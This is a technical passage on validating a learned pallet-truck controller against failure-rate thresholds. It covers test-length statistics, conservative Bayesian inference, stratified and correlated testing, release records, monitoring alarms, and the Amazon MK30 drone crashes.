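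A simulator that engineers have tuned to past incidents will reproduce those incidents whether or not it can predict new ones. The operator can test its predictions against data held back from the tuning. For example, the operator might tune the simulator on the close encounters from the first two months of the pilot, then use it to predict the number and location of those in the third. If the simulator predicts 30 close encounters, mostly at the dock, and the trucks have 60, mostly at a junction, it has failed the test.

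## Testing whether a controller meets its threshold

The operator of the hypothetical fleet has fitted better lamps at its pilot site and has to repeat the pilot. With the new lamps, its simulation predicts one failure to yield in about 9,000 vehicle-hours, well within the limit of one in 1,000. Before the trucks start, the operator has to choose how many hours they will run and how many failures it will accept, which together make up the validation target.

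### The zero-failure rule

The simplest target is a fixed number of hours without a failure, long enough that trucks at or beyond the limit would rarely get through it by luck. If $R$ is the failure threshold, the Poisson model gives trucks exactly at the limit a probability of $e^{-RT}$ of running $T$ hours without a failure. The operator chooses the largest such probability it will accept, called the significance level $\alpha$, and solves for $T$:

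$$T = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{R}$$

Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 uses the same formula for road tests. At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and its negative logarithm is about 3. The trucks therefore need 3,000 hours without a failure to yield, which five pilot trucks can complete in eight weeks. The harm threshold of one serious injury per million hours requires 3 million hours without one. The whole fleet would need seven and a half years to complete those hours, and trucks exactly at the threshold would cause three serious injuries on average in that time.

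Picking arms are quicker to test because they handle so many items an hour. He et al. cite a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. An arm making 600 picks an hour could show in 50 hours that it meets this threshold, if it had no failures.

The rule rejects most trucks that exceed the failure limit, but also many that meet it. A truck that averages one failure in 2,000 hours, half the allowed rate, still fails the test 78% of the time. A truck would need a failure rate 58 times lower than the limit to have a 95% chance of passing.

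Allowing some failures makes the test fairer but longer. For $k$ allowed failures, the operator looks for the $T$ at which trucks exactly at the limit have a 5% chance of $k$ failures or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{(RT)^i e^{-RT}}{i!} = 0.05$$

| Failures allowed | Hours of testing | Chance of rejecting a truck that fails once in 2,000 hours | Chance of rejecting a truck that fails once in 9,000 hours |
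|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 78% | 28% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 69% | 10% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 61% | 3% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 43% | under 1% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 23% | under 1% |

If the operator trusts its new prediction, it could reasonably choose the test that allows two failures in 6,300 hours. This would take the five trucks 16 weeks instead of eight, but it would cut the risk of rejecting a good policy from 28% to 3%. No test of practical length helps much if the trucks are only slightly better than required. With a failure rate 20% below the limit, they would need roughly 60,000 hours for an even chance of passing.

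### Repeating or extending a failed test

Suppose a truck fails to yield 2,000 hours into a zero-failure test, and a manager proposes restarting the test. Trucks whose failure rate is exactly at the limit have a 5% chance of passing each full test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three and a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14. If the test restarts after every failure, with no limit on restarts, they are certain to pass eventually. They will need an average of 19,000 hours to complete 3,000 in a row without a failure, which is 17 days of work for the full fleet.

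A new test is legitimate after a real change, such as the new lamps. But if the developers retrain the policy slightly after every failure without removing the cause, each version is just another attempt to pass. The operator should record how many versions it has tested and ask for evidence that each change fixes the failure that prompted it.

Extending the test causes a similar problem. The operator might plan for 3,000 hours without a failure, see one, and continue to 4,700 hours because the table allows one failure in that time. Trucks at the limit then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and a further extension to 6,300 hours with two failures raises this to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason.

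An extension does no harm if the operator plans it in advance and sets the pass criteria to allow for it. For example, the trucks could pass after 3,510 hours with no failures, or after 5,170 hours with one. Trucks with a failure rate exactly at the limit have a 3% chance of passing at 3,510 hours and a 2% chance of passing at 5,170 hours, so their total chance of passing is still 5%.

Sequential tests extend this idea by letting the operator check the result continuously. In the best-known version, from the statistician Abraham Wald, the operator compares two failure rates and calculates how much better one of them explains the record. For one failure in 2,000 hours against one in 1,000, the ratio after $k$ failures in $T$ hours is

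$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k} e^{T/2000}$$

If the operator accepts a 5% chance of passing trucks at the limit and a 20% chance of rejecting trucks twice as good, it passes them when the likelihood ratio reaches 16 and rejects them when it falls to 0.21. With no failures, the trucks pass after about 5,500 hours, and each failure adds 1,400 hours. The operator rejects them if a third failure comes within the first 1,040 hours. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 12,000 hours for trucks twice as good as required, while a fixed-length test with similar error rates takes 19,400.

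The shortest possible passing test is longer than under the zero-failure rule, so Betschinske and colleagues see the main benefit as being able to stop at any time. They also criticise a published version for driver assistance systems that compares the acceptable failure rate with a worse one. For the pallet trucks, this would mean comparing one failure in 1,000 hours with one in 500. With both error rates set at 5%, trucks that fail once in 690 hours would pass half the time, although their failure rate is 44% above the limit.

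### Failure rates too low to test

For very strict thresholds, the zero-failure rule requires an impossible amount of testing. He and colleagues give the threshold for aircraft as one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing that an aircraft meets it would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or 342 years of continuous flying by a thousand aircraft.

Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, made this argument about critical software in the early 1990s. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises their conclusion that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can demonstrate it on its own. Any failure during the test makes that reliability even harder to demonstrate.

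Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation later applied the argument to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without one to show at 95% confidence that they were no worse. If their rate of fatal accidents were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the test would take almost 5 billion miles, and about 43 fatal accidents would happen during it.

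This result is hard to dispute, but it applies only to testing the whole machine for the final harm, with no other evidence. One alternative is to test for a more frequent event. Setting the limit on failures to yield instead of injuries has already cut the pallet trucks' test from 3 million hours to 3,000. However, the shorter test assumes that the share of failures that injure someone is known. Suppose the operator estimated that nothing prevents contact in 10% of dangerous encounters because 20 of 200 staged encounters ended in contact. The 97.5% upper confidence bound on that share is 15%, which tightens the failure threshold to one in 1,500 hours. Testing that threshold at 97.5% confidence, which keeps the combined confidence at 95%, takes 5,500 hours. The other shares in the calculation also need upper bounds, so the full test would take even longer, though still far less than 3 million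 hours.

Redundancy can also shorten the test. If the policy runs 3,000 hours without failing to yield and the scanner makes no mistake in 300 staged encounters, the bounds are one failure in 1,000 hours and one missed stop in 100 encounters. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person at most once in 100,000 hours, with at least 90% confidence. Testing the pair directly for that rate would take 230,000 hours. The shorter test is not enough if the policy and the scanner share a blind spot.

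### Conservative Bayesian inference

The remaining reply is to use Bayesian statistics, where the prior distribution can include evidence from before the test. But the choice of prior can shorten the test even without such evidence. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, requires the usual 3,000 failure-free hours. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice that statisticians also regard as uninformative, requires only 1,920 because it gives more weight to rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify less testing, and they recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include other knowledge.

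Some researchers use actual records instead. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) combines a chosen prior with two years of Californian data on disengagements, mainly Waymo's, to plan further tests. A disengagement occurs when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating such data as a measure of safety, because drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a real danger. A downward trend in disengagements also doesn't guarantee that the latest software update is an improvement.

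Their own method, conservative Bayesian inference, avoids specifying a full prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the policy fails at most once in 10,000 hours". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. For a test without failures, the worst case is that a good policy only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, since these are the hardest to tell apart. If $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than a goal $\varepsilon$, and $R$ is again the limit, the confidence after $T$ hours is approximately

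$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)e^{-RT}}$$

With a goal of one failure in 10,000 hours, the pallet trucks need the following test to reach 95%:

| Prior confidence that the policy meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

A strong prior belief therefore shortens the zero-failure test by almost three-quarters, while a weak one lengthens it. The pattern is the same for driverless cars. Zhao and colleagues calculate that showing a car is 100 times better than human drivers takes 275 million miles under the ordinary rule, 69 million if they are 90% sure beforehand that it meets this goal, and 476 million if they are only 10% sure.

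The danger is that the method has no check on the assessor's stated belief, although it is conservative about everything left unstated. In the last row of the table, someone who is already 95% sure can release the trucks without testing them. Even at 90%, the short test does little to stop a bad policy, because trucks just over the limit have a 44% chance of running 830 hours without a failure. Most of the protection comes from the belief that such trucks are rare. If the evidence justified only 50% confidence, the same failure-free test would raise it to 68%, not 95%.

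Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved to meet their goal. They expect the best support to come from simple safety functions that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. Such functions could help with a limit on contacts or injuries, but not with the limit on failures to yield, because the operator scores the policy's commands before the scanner intervenes. The operator's main evidence about the policy is a simulation whose last prediction was wrong by a factor of nine, so 90% confidence would be hard to defend and the ordinary test is the better choice here.

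If the assessor assumes that no policy can do better than one failure in a million hours, a single failure also raises the pallet trucks' required test time from 830 hours to about 7,700. The ordinary test with one allowed failure takes 4,700 hours. The increase is large because, in the worst case, a good policy would now almost never fail, so even one failure is strong evidence that this policy is not good.

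The result also depends on how much detail the log contains. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can make two kinds of error, a false alarm and a missed danger. After one error, an assessor who knows only that an error occurred can regain 95% confidence with a moderate amount of further testing. An assessor who knows which kind it was may need a thousand times as much. If the prior evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor never makes that kind of error, no amount of testing is enough. A log without this detail can therefore make a careful calculation too optimistic. When the kind of error is unknown, it is safest to calculate the confidence for each possibility and use the lowest.

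Evidence from one site applies to another only to the extent that the assessor trusts the comparison between them. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the cars, the cars would need to drive another 19 million miles there. If she is only 80% sure, they would need to drive 170 million, more than in the original test, because she has no separate belief that they meet their goal in the second city.

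### What the Darmstadt review found

In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing. For each, they asked whether engineers can calculate the reduction, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing before anyone can use the method, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internal design. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement.

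| Approach | How it saves testing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the harm threshold | Tests for failures instead of harm | Engineers may overlook dependencies between the probabilities |
| Decomposing the failure | Counts a more frequent event that precedes it | Probabilities from an older system may not apply to a new one |
| Redundancy | Tests separate channels one by one | Channels may share weaknesses, and finding these requires the full design |
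| Lower certainty | Accepts less confidence or a smaller safety factor | A reduction without good reasons could count as negligence |
| Sequential testing | Stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient | The error guarantee fails if engineers choose the wrong rates to compare |
| Bayesian statistics | Counts earlier evidence | No standard method turns expert knowledge into a prior |
| High-yield routes | Drives where failures are likely, then corrects for this | Nobody has worked out the correction for road tests |
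| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near failures | The estimate depends on how engineers measure nearness |
| Virtual road tests | Replays recorded drives through new software | No published method adapts recordings to new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Replaces distance with selected situations | No agreed measure shows when the selection is complete |

All ten had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings. Continental, which supplies driver assistance technology, funded the review and employs two of its authors. A supplier gains from shorter tests, so the review's negative conclusion is more credible than a favourable one would have been.

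Lowering the required confidence level is the easiest approach to apply. ISO 21448 prescribes no level, and its example uses 67%. That level would shorten the pallet trucks' zero-failure test to 1,100 hours, but trucks with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass a third of the time.

The review deals with road vehicles, for which a full test may be impractical. The pallet truck operator can test a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours within weeks, so it does not need the riskier shortcuts. It would gain more by checking whether its 3,000 test hours provide 3,000 hours' worth of evidence.

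### When test hours are not independent

All 100 trucks together can complete 3,000 hours in less than three days. Measured by hours alone, this is the same evidence as eight weeks with five trucks, but it covers only three days of weather, deliveries and shifts in one building, and every truck runs the same policy.

Suppose that low sun shines through the dock doors on one day in 20, and that on those days the trucks fail to yield an average of once every 25 hours. On other days they never fail. Their long-run average is one failure in 500 hours, twice the limit, and under the Poisson model they would have a 0.25% chance of passing the zero-failure test. But if the whole fleet runs for three days, the test will probably include no low-sun days, and the trucks will pass 86% of the time. If five trucks run for 55 days, they will pass 8% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least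 one low-sun day, the operator has to test on 59 days, however many trucks it uses. If the sun is low only in winter, testing on 59 days in summer will not reveal the failures.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. The surroundings may remain in a state that the software handles badly. The software may also store a wrong value after one failure and then fail again, or conditions may get steadily harder, as in a warehouse before a holiday.

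One extension of conservative Bayesian inference covers assessors who doubt that the test runs are independent. If such an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a growing record without failures may eventually lower that confidence. In some cases, a few failures would even have left her more confident than none. Salako and Muhammad find the same decline and explain that if easy conditions persist, even a bad system is fairly likely to have a long run without failures. After enough hours without a failure, the assessor should start to wonder whether the test has included any difficult conditions.

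The operator should spread the test hours across more days and sites. Ten trucks at three sites over four months provide better evidence than 100 trucks at one site for 12 days, although the total hours are about the same. The operator should also report the number of days, shifts and sites along with the hours, because readers cannot tell from "3,000 hours" alone which test it ran.

### Dividing the test by condition

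More days alone do not ensure that the trucks spend enough time in each condition. Suppose the operator divides its domain into four conditions and runs 3,000 failure-free hours in the proportions of normal work:

| Condition | Share of normal hours | Hours in the test | What the test shows at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright aisles | 80% | 2,400 | At most one failure in 800 hours |
| Busy junctions | 12% | 360 | At most one in 120 |
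| Loading dock | 5% | 150 | At most one in 50 |
| Cold store | 3% | 90 | At most one in 30 |

The fleet has passed overall, but not in any of the four conditions separately. Trucks that failed once in 200 hours on the dock and once in 10,000 hours elsewhere would still have a 36% chance of passing this test.

In a stratified test, the operator sets a separate target number of hours for each condition. At 3,000 hours each, the four conditions take 12,000 hours. Reaching 3,000 hours in the cold store through normal work would take 100,000 hours, so the operator has to send trucks there more often than usual. To estimate the fleet's overall failure rate, the operator then weights each result by that condition's share of normal hours.

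The trucks must pass in every condition, so if they are at or beyond the limit in any one, they still have at most a 5% chance of passing overall, and the operator does not need a stricter confidence level for each condition. However, requiring every pass makes the test more likely to reject good trucks. Trucks that fail once in 9,000 hours in every condition have only a 26% chance of passing four zero-failure tests. Allowing two failures in 6,300 hours for each condition raises that chance to 87%. This takes about 25,000 hours in total, which 20 trucks can complete in 16 weeks.

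Each extra condition adds thousands of hours of testing, so the operator should separate only those that plausibly change the failure rate and that the trucks' logs can identify. Salako and Muhammad define narrow conditions for cars, such as dry urban junctions by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version. A warehouse could define its conditions by light, traffic and load. Even within one condition, a junction with one blind corner might pass because failures there are averaged with results from three easy corners.

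The operator has to decide the conditions before the test starts. Otherwise, if a truck fails while carrying a tall load, the operator could put tall loads in a separate class and drop that class from the results, which would only remove the failure from the data. The operator may exclude tall loads from the operating domain if the trucks really stop carrying them, but the remaining conditions then need a new test. It can also exclude conditions from the start if they are rare and would take long to test. For example, if the cold store accounts for only 3% of the work, the operator can keep manual trucks there and save 6,300 hours of testing.

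## Releasing the controller and revising the threshold in service

The operator of the invented fleet repeats its pilot with the new lamps. It leaves the cold store to manual trucks and tests the policy for 6,300 vehicle-hours in each of the other three conditions, allowing at most two failures to yield per condition. The policy passes, with one failure in the bright aisles, none at the busy junctions and two on the loading dock. The operator still has to decide what restrictions to put on the 100 trucks and what should trigger their withdrawal from service.

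### What the release record contains

The decision should be in writing, because people may later disagree about what the operator approved. A record for the pallet trucks could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm threshold | One serious injury to a person on foot per million vehicle-hours, based on the manual trucks' record. Workers' representatives accepted it on condition that the operator later reaches 0.25 per million |
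| Failure threshold | One failure to yield per 1,000 hours, with the definition of a failure and the three probabilities that link failures to injuries |
| Evidence | Policy version, scanner settings, test sites and dates, and a description of all three failures |
| Restrictions | No work in the cold store, no driving on the dock when a lamp is out, and no more trucks per aisle than in the test |
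| Stop conditions | A serious injury, a second contact with a person within 12 months, 16 failures to yield in a week, or a scanner that misses the dummy in its daily check |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the policy, the sensors or the sites change |

The head of operations gains from an early release, so a safety manager who reports to someone else should also have to sign the release. The workers' representatives should confirm only that the harm threshold is the one they accepted. Asking them to vouch for the test statistics would make them share the blame for evidence they did not produce.

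The fleet should stop after a serious injury, even though the harm threshold permits one every two and a half years on average. If the policy fails once in 9,000 hours, as the simulation predicts, and one failure in 1,000 seriously injures someone, the fleet should cause such an injury about once in 22 years. The chance of one in the first year would be only 4%, so an injury that early would be a good reason to doubt the prediction.

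The record also has to define "stop". *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misjudged the situation and started to pull over instead of staying where it was. A pallet truck that has touched someone should likewise stand still until a person has looked under it, not drive to a parking bay.

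### What developers publish and what the rules require

Companies often publish how far their machines have driven, which is not a release criterion. For example, Aurora reports 500,000 driverless miles for its trucks, but readers cannot tell from that figure what failure rate the company required before it removed the driver.

Negri discloses more in his proposed framework for Amazon's warehouse robots, which sets a numerical criterion for each of its eight safety requirements. After detecting a person within braking distance, the robot must command a stop within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. When the software detects unfamiliar inputs or a degraded sensor, the robot must slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. The criteria are not all consistent, because the robot must detect at least 99% of hazards with one type of sensor out of action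 but only 98% with all of them working.

None of the eight criteria measures failures per hour, so a robot could meet them all without anyone knowing how often it endangers a person. The planned trials could put an upper bound on that rate. Ten robots running day and night for 30 days would complete 7,200 hours, and if none failed, the 95% upper bound would be one failure in 2,400 hours. The next stage, with 120 robots for six months, could lower the bound to about one in 175,000 hours.

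The standards do not set a permitted failure rate for the operator either. R15.08, the US standard for industrial mobile robots, calls for a risk assessment of each site, but the assessment leads to protections such as slow zones rather than a permitted rate of failures to yield. The performance levels in ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, do not cover the learned policy.

Negri also matches his framework to six articles of the European Union's AI Act, including those on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. He matches Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, to his own criterion of detecting 98% of hazards, a figure that does not come from the Act. A company that follows all of these rules still has to derive and defend the failure rate of its learned controller.

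### Choosing an alarm count

At the failure threshold, the fleet fails to yield 400 times a year, or about 7.7 times a week. The weekly count varies by chance, so an alarm at eight failures would go off in half of all weeks. The Poisson model gives the following results for higher counts:

| Failures in a week that trigger the alarm | False alarms if the fleet is exactly at its limit | Average time to detect a doubled failure rate |
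|---|---|---|
| 12 | One in 11 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 14 | One in 38 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 16 | One in 3.3 years | 2.1 weeks |
| 18 | One in 18 years | 3.5 weeks |

The operator sets the alarm at 16 failures. If the failure rate doubles, the fleet will have about 16 more failures than its limit permits before the alarm goes off, adding an average of 0.016 serious injuries. An alarm at 12 would avoid about seven of those failures, but a fleet at its limit would set it off almost five times a year, and staff might stop taking it seriously. The trucks should stop as soon as the count reaches 16 rather than at the end of the week, because if a bad update causes one failure in 100 hours, the fleet will reach 16 in a day and a half.

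This alarm is not enough for a fleet that is supposed to fail much less often than its limit allows. At the predicted rate of one failure in 9,000 hours, the trucks fail about 0.85 times a week, and the rate could rise several times over without ever producing 16 failures. The operator can therefore investigate, without stopping the fleet, whenever there are five or more failures in a week. At the predicted rate, this would happen by chance about once in ten years. If the rate rose to the limit, there would be an 88% chance of five or more failures in the first week.

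Detecting slow changes requires counting failures over a longer period. A fleet with a failure rate 25% above its limit would take an average of 27 weeks to set off the weekly alarm at 16 failures. A fleet at its limit has about 100 failures in 13 weeks. A second alarm, set at 120 failures per 13-week quarter, would go off falsely about once in nine years and would catch a 25% excess in about two-thirds of quarters.

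Fleet totals can still hide a rise in failures at the dock, which provides only about 5% of the hours. At its limit, the dock has one failure every two and a half weeks. Doubling that rate would raise the fleet's weekly count from 7.7 to 8.1. Even a separate alarm for the dock, set at ten failures a quarter, would take about five months to detect the change. The operator should therefore also use a dummy to restage crossings on the dock every month.

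These figures all assume independent failures. If failures at the limit came in pairs, because a truck that misreads a person often does so again a minute later, the alarm at 16 would go off about every 23 weeks instead of every 3.3 years. The operator should still count every failure that meets the definition, but record which ones are related so that investigators can see when an alarm has a single cause.

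A very low failure count can also be a warning. At the predicted rate, the chance of six weeks without a failure is about 0.6%. The policy may have improved, but the logging software may also have stopped working, or the trucks may no longer detect the people they fail to yield to. A weekly review of randomly chosen footage from fixed cameras would help distinguish these explanations.

Negri's framework instead requires an investigation within 24 hours if a safety indicator gets more than 5% worse. The deadline is strict, but the trigger is loose for an indicator that starts near 100%. A 5% fall in hazard detection, from 98% to 93.1%, raises the share of missed hazards from 2% to 6.9%. An alarm on the number of misses would go off much earlier.

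The operator also has to monitor the link between failures and injuries, because the failure threshold depends on it. The operator originally estimated that one failure in 200 ends in contact, so 44 failures a year should produce about 0.22 contacts. If that estimate is right, the chance of two contacts in a year is only 2%. Two contacts would therefore suggest that failures are more dangerous than the operator assumed and that the threshold is too loose, even if the failure count is low. This is why a second contact within 12 months is one of the stop conditions.

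### Two drones in four minutes

A software update can make identical machines fail within minutes of each other. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in flight at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, says the first drone was 217 feet up, returning from a practice delivery. The second shut down four minutes later at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt.

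The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" as the probable cause of one drone's loss of power, according to the record copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the NTSB told the New York Post both drones had wrongly determined that they had landed.

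Sources disagree about the role of rain. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the drones' lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, more prone to errors in rain. But the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The stated probable cause does not include rain, so the evidence is much stronger for the software's role than for the rain's.

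An earlier change to the hardware may also have mattered. The previous model had two metal switches that closed when it touched the ground, and its software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors detected one, so one wrong lidar reading could not have shut it down. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30, and three unnamed people told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon calls this misleading and says it had found other ways to do the switches' job. Whoever is right, flights with the switches could not show how often the MK30 would wrongly register a landing.

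The accounts do not establish that the altitude software was learned, but the timing of the failures is relevant to any fleet that shares software. If such shutdowns were independent and happened once in 1,000 flight hours, the chance that the second drone would fail within four minutes of the first would be 1 in 15,000. FLYING reports that two MK30s struck the same crane in Arizona the following October, and that the second arrived while the crane's operator was still investigating the first impact. A company that waits for an investigation before stopping its fleet can lose a second machine to the same cause. After one unexplained contact, all pallet trucks with the same policy should stop automatically.

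Amazon limited the harm by testing the update away from the public. It paused its commercial deliveries (reported in Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*), although it said the crashes were not the main reason. Before resuming, it needed the Federal Aviation Administration to approve its software changes, which the agency did in March 2025. A warehouse operator may have no such regulator, so its release record should name someone outside the project who must approve a restart.

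### Changes that void earlier evidence

OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable if the items it handles and its surroundings stay constant, and that a change to either can affect what it does. Not every change voids all the evidence, though:

| Change | What the operator has to establish again | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | The failure rate, and how often a failure puts someone in danger | Counts of crossings, tests of the scanner's hardware |
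| New camera or scanner | The failure rate, the share of dangerous encounters that end in contact, and shared blind spots | Counts of crossings |
| New site | How often hard crossings occur, and in what light and on what floors | Results for conditions that also occur at the new site |
| Peak season | Crossings per hour, traffic in each aisle, and how temporary staff behave | Results for normal weeks |

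Some changes are easy to overlook because the controller itself stays the same. In one of Negri's scenarios, a system designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the delay in processing sensor data rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, a robot then travels about 30 centimetres further before it starts to brake. In another, 15 people and eight robots share a space, and the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds although every component is within its specification. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they show why the release record limits the number of trucks per aisle.

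Peak season also affects monitoring. If each truck works 30% more hours, a fleet at its limit averages ten failures a week, and the alarm set at 16 will go off falsely about once every 20 weeks. The operator can raise the alarm count to match the extra hours. But if twice as many people cross the trucks' paths, the operator should leave the count unchanged, because the limit is per vehicle-hour and the trucks are endangering people more often.

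### Approving a changed controller

The safest option after retraining is to repeat the whole test. Testing three conditions for 6,300 hours each takes 20 trucks about 12 weeks, so a developer that releases an update every month would never finish testing one before the next was due. The operator can accept fewer, larger updates, or look for a quicker way to reject bad versions before the full test.

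Regression tests run the new version on recorded or simulated scenes that the old version has already faced. Suppose the old policy failed in 40 of 1,000 hard crossings and the new one fails in 30. The change might have removed 25 of the old failures and added 15 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would happen about 8% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. The 15 new failures are more informative, because they may share a cause that the developers can fix. A regression test can justify rejecting a version, but passing is not enough for release, because the new policy may fail in scenes that the old one never encountered.

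In a staged release, a few trucks get the new version first. If the update has raised the failure rate to one in 100 hours, five trucks will fail about four times in the first week, compared with 77 times if the whole fleet had the update. But those five trucks complete only 770 hours in two weeks. Even if none of them failed in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in about 260 hours, well above the limit.

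The operator can combine the two approaches. It could run regression tests first, then put the new version on five trucks for two weeks and on 20 trucks for four more weeks. This would give about 6,900 hours before the other 80 trucks get the update, enough for the test that allows two failures in 6,300 hours. That test covers only the overall failure rate, so the operator would still need extra hours at the junctions and on the dock. Running the first trucks at half speed would reduce the danger, but those hours would not be evidence about trucks at full speed.

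A change that only makes the trucks more cautious, such as a lower top speed, may not need the full test. The operator should still check that slower trucks do not cause queues.

### How a threshold drifts

Restarting the count after each alarm can loosen a threshold without anyone deciding to accept more injuries. A fleet with twice its permitted failure rate sets off the alarm at 16 in almost half of all weeks. If each review looks at only one week, finds no obvious fault and resets the count, every alarm can seem like bad luck. But a fleet exactly at its limit has only about a 1 in 400 chance of two alarms in the same quarter. The operator should therefore keep a running count that nobody can reset, and after a second alarm in a quarter, leave the fleet stopped until it has found and fixed the cause.

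Reclassifying failures has a similar effect. Suppose the log shows 18 failures in a week, and reviewers decide that in three of them the person was just outside the truck's path. Each decision may be reasonable, but the count falls to 15 and the fleet keeps running. If reviewers routinely remove one failure in five, the average time to detect a doubled failure rate rises from 2.1 to 5.6 weeks. Reviewers should not know how close the week's count is to triggering an alarm, and they should also examine encounters that the software scored as safe.

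The third way is to change the limit itself. An operator whose trucks fail once in 700 hours may conclude that failures injure people half as often as it assumed, which would loosen the limit to one failure in 500 hours. The conclusion may be correct, but an operator that looks for such evidence only after a breach will tend to find errors that favour its trucks. It should review the three probabilities on a fixed date each year, look equally hard for errors in both directions, and apply a looser limit only to later data. The people who accepted the harm threshold should also have to approve the change.

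If an alarm is set relative to recent performance, it becomes more lenient as the fleet gets worse, even though no one has decided to relax the threshold. If the operator compares each quarter with the one before and the failure rate rises by 10% every time, no quarter looks alarming, yet the rate more than doubles in two years. The number of failures that triggers an alarm should be calculated from the failure threshold, which does not change when the fleet gets worse.

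A good record can justify tightening the limit. The representatives' later target of 0.25 serious injuries per million hours corresponds to one failure in 4,000 hours. If the fleet has the predicted 44 failures in its first year, the 95% upper bound is about one failure in 7,000 hours, and the operator can adopt the stricter limit at once, provided that failures injure people as rarely as it assumed. Monitoring will then be slower, because the new limit permits about 1.9 failures a week. With an alarm set at seven, which would go off falsely about once in five years, the operator would take ten weeks on average to detect a doubled rate.
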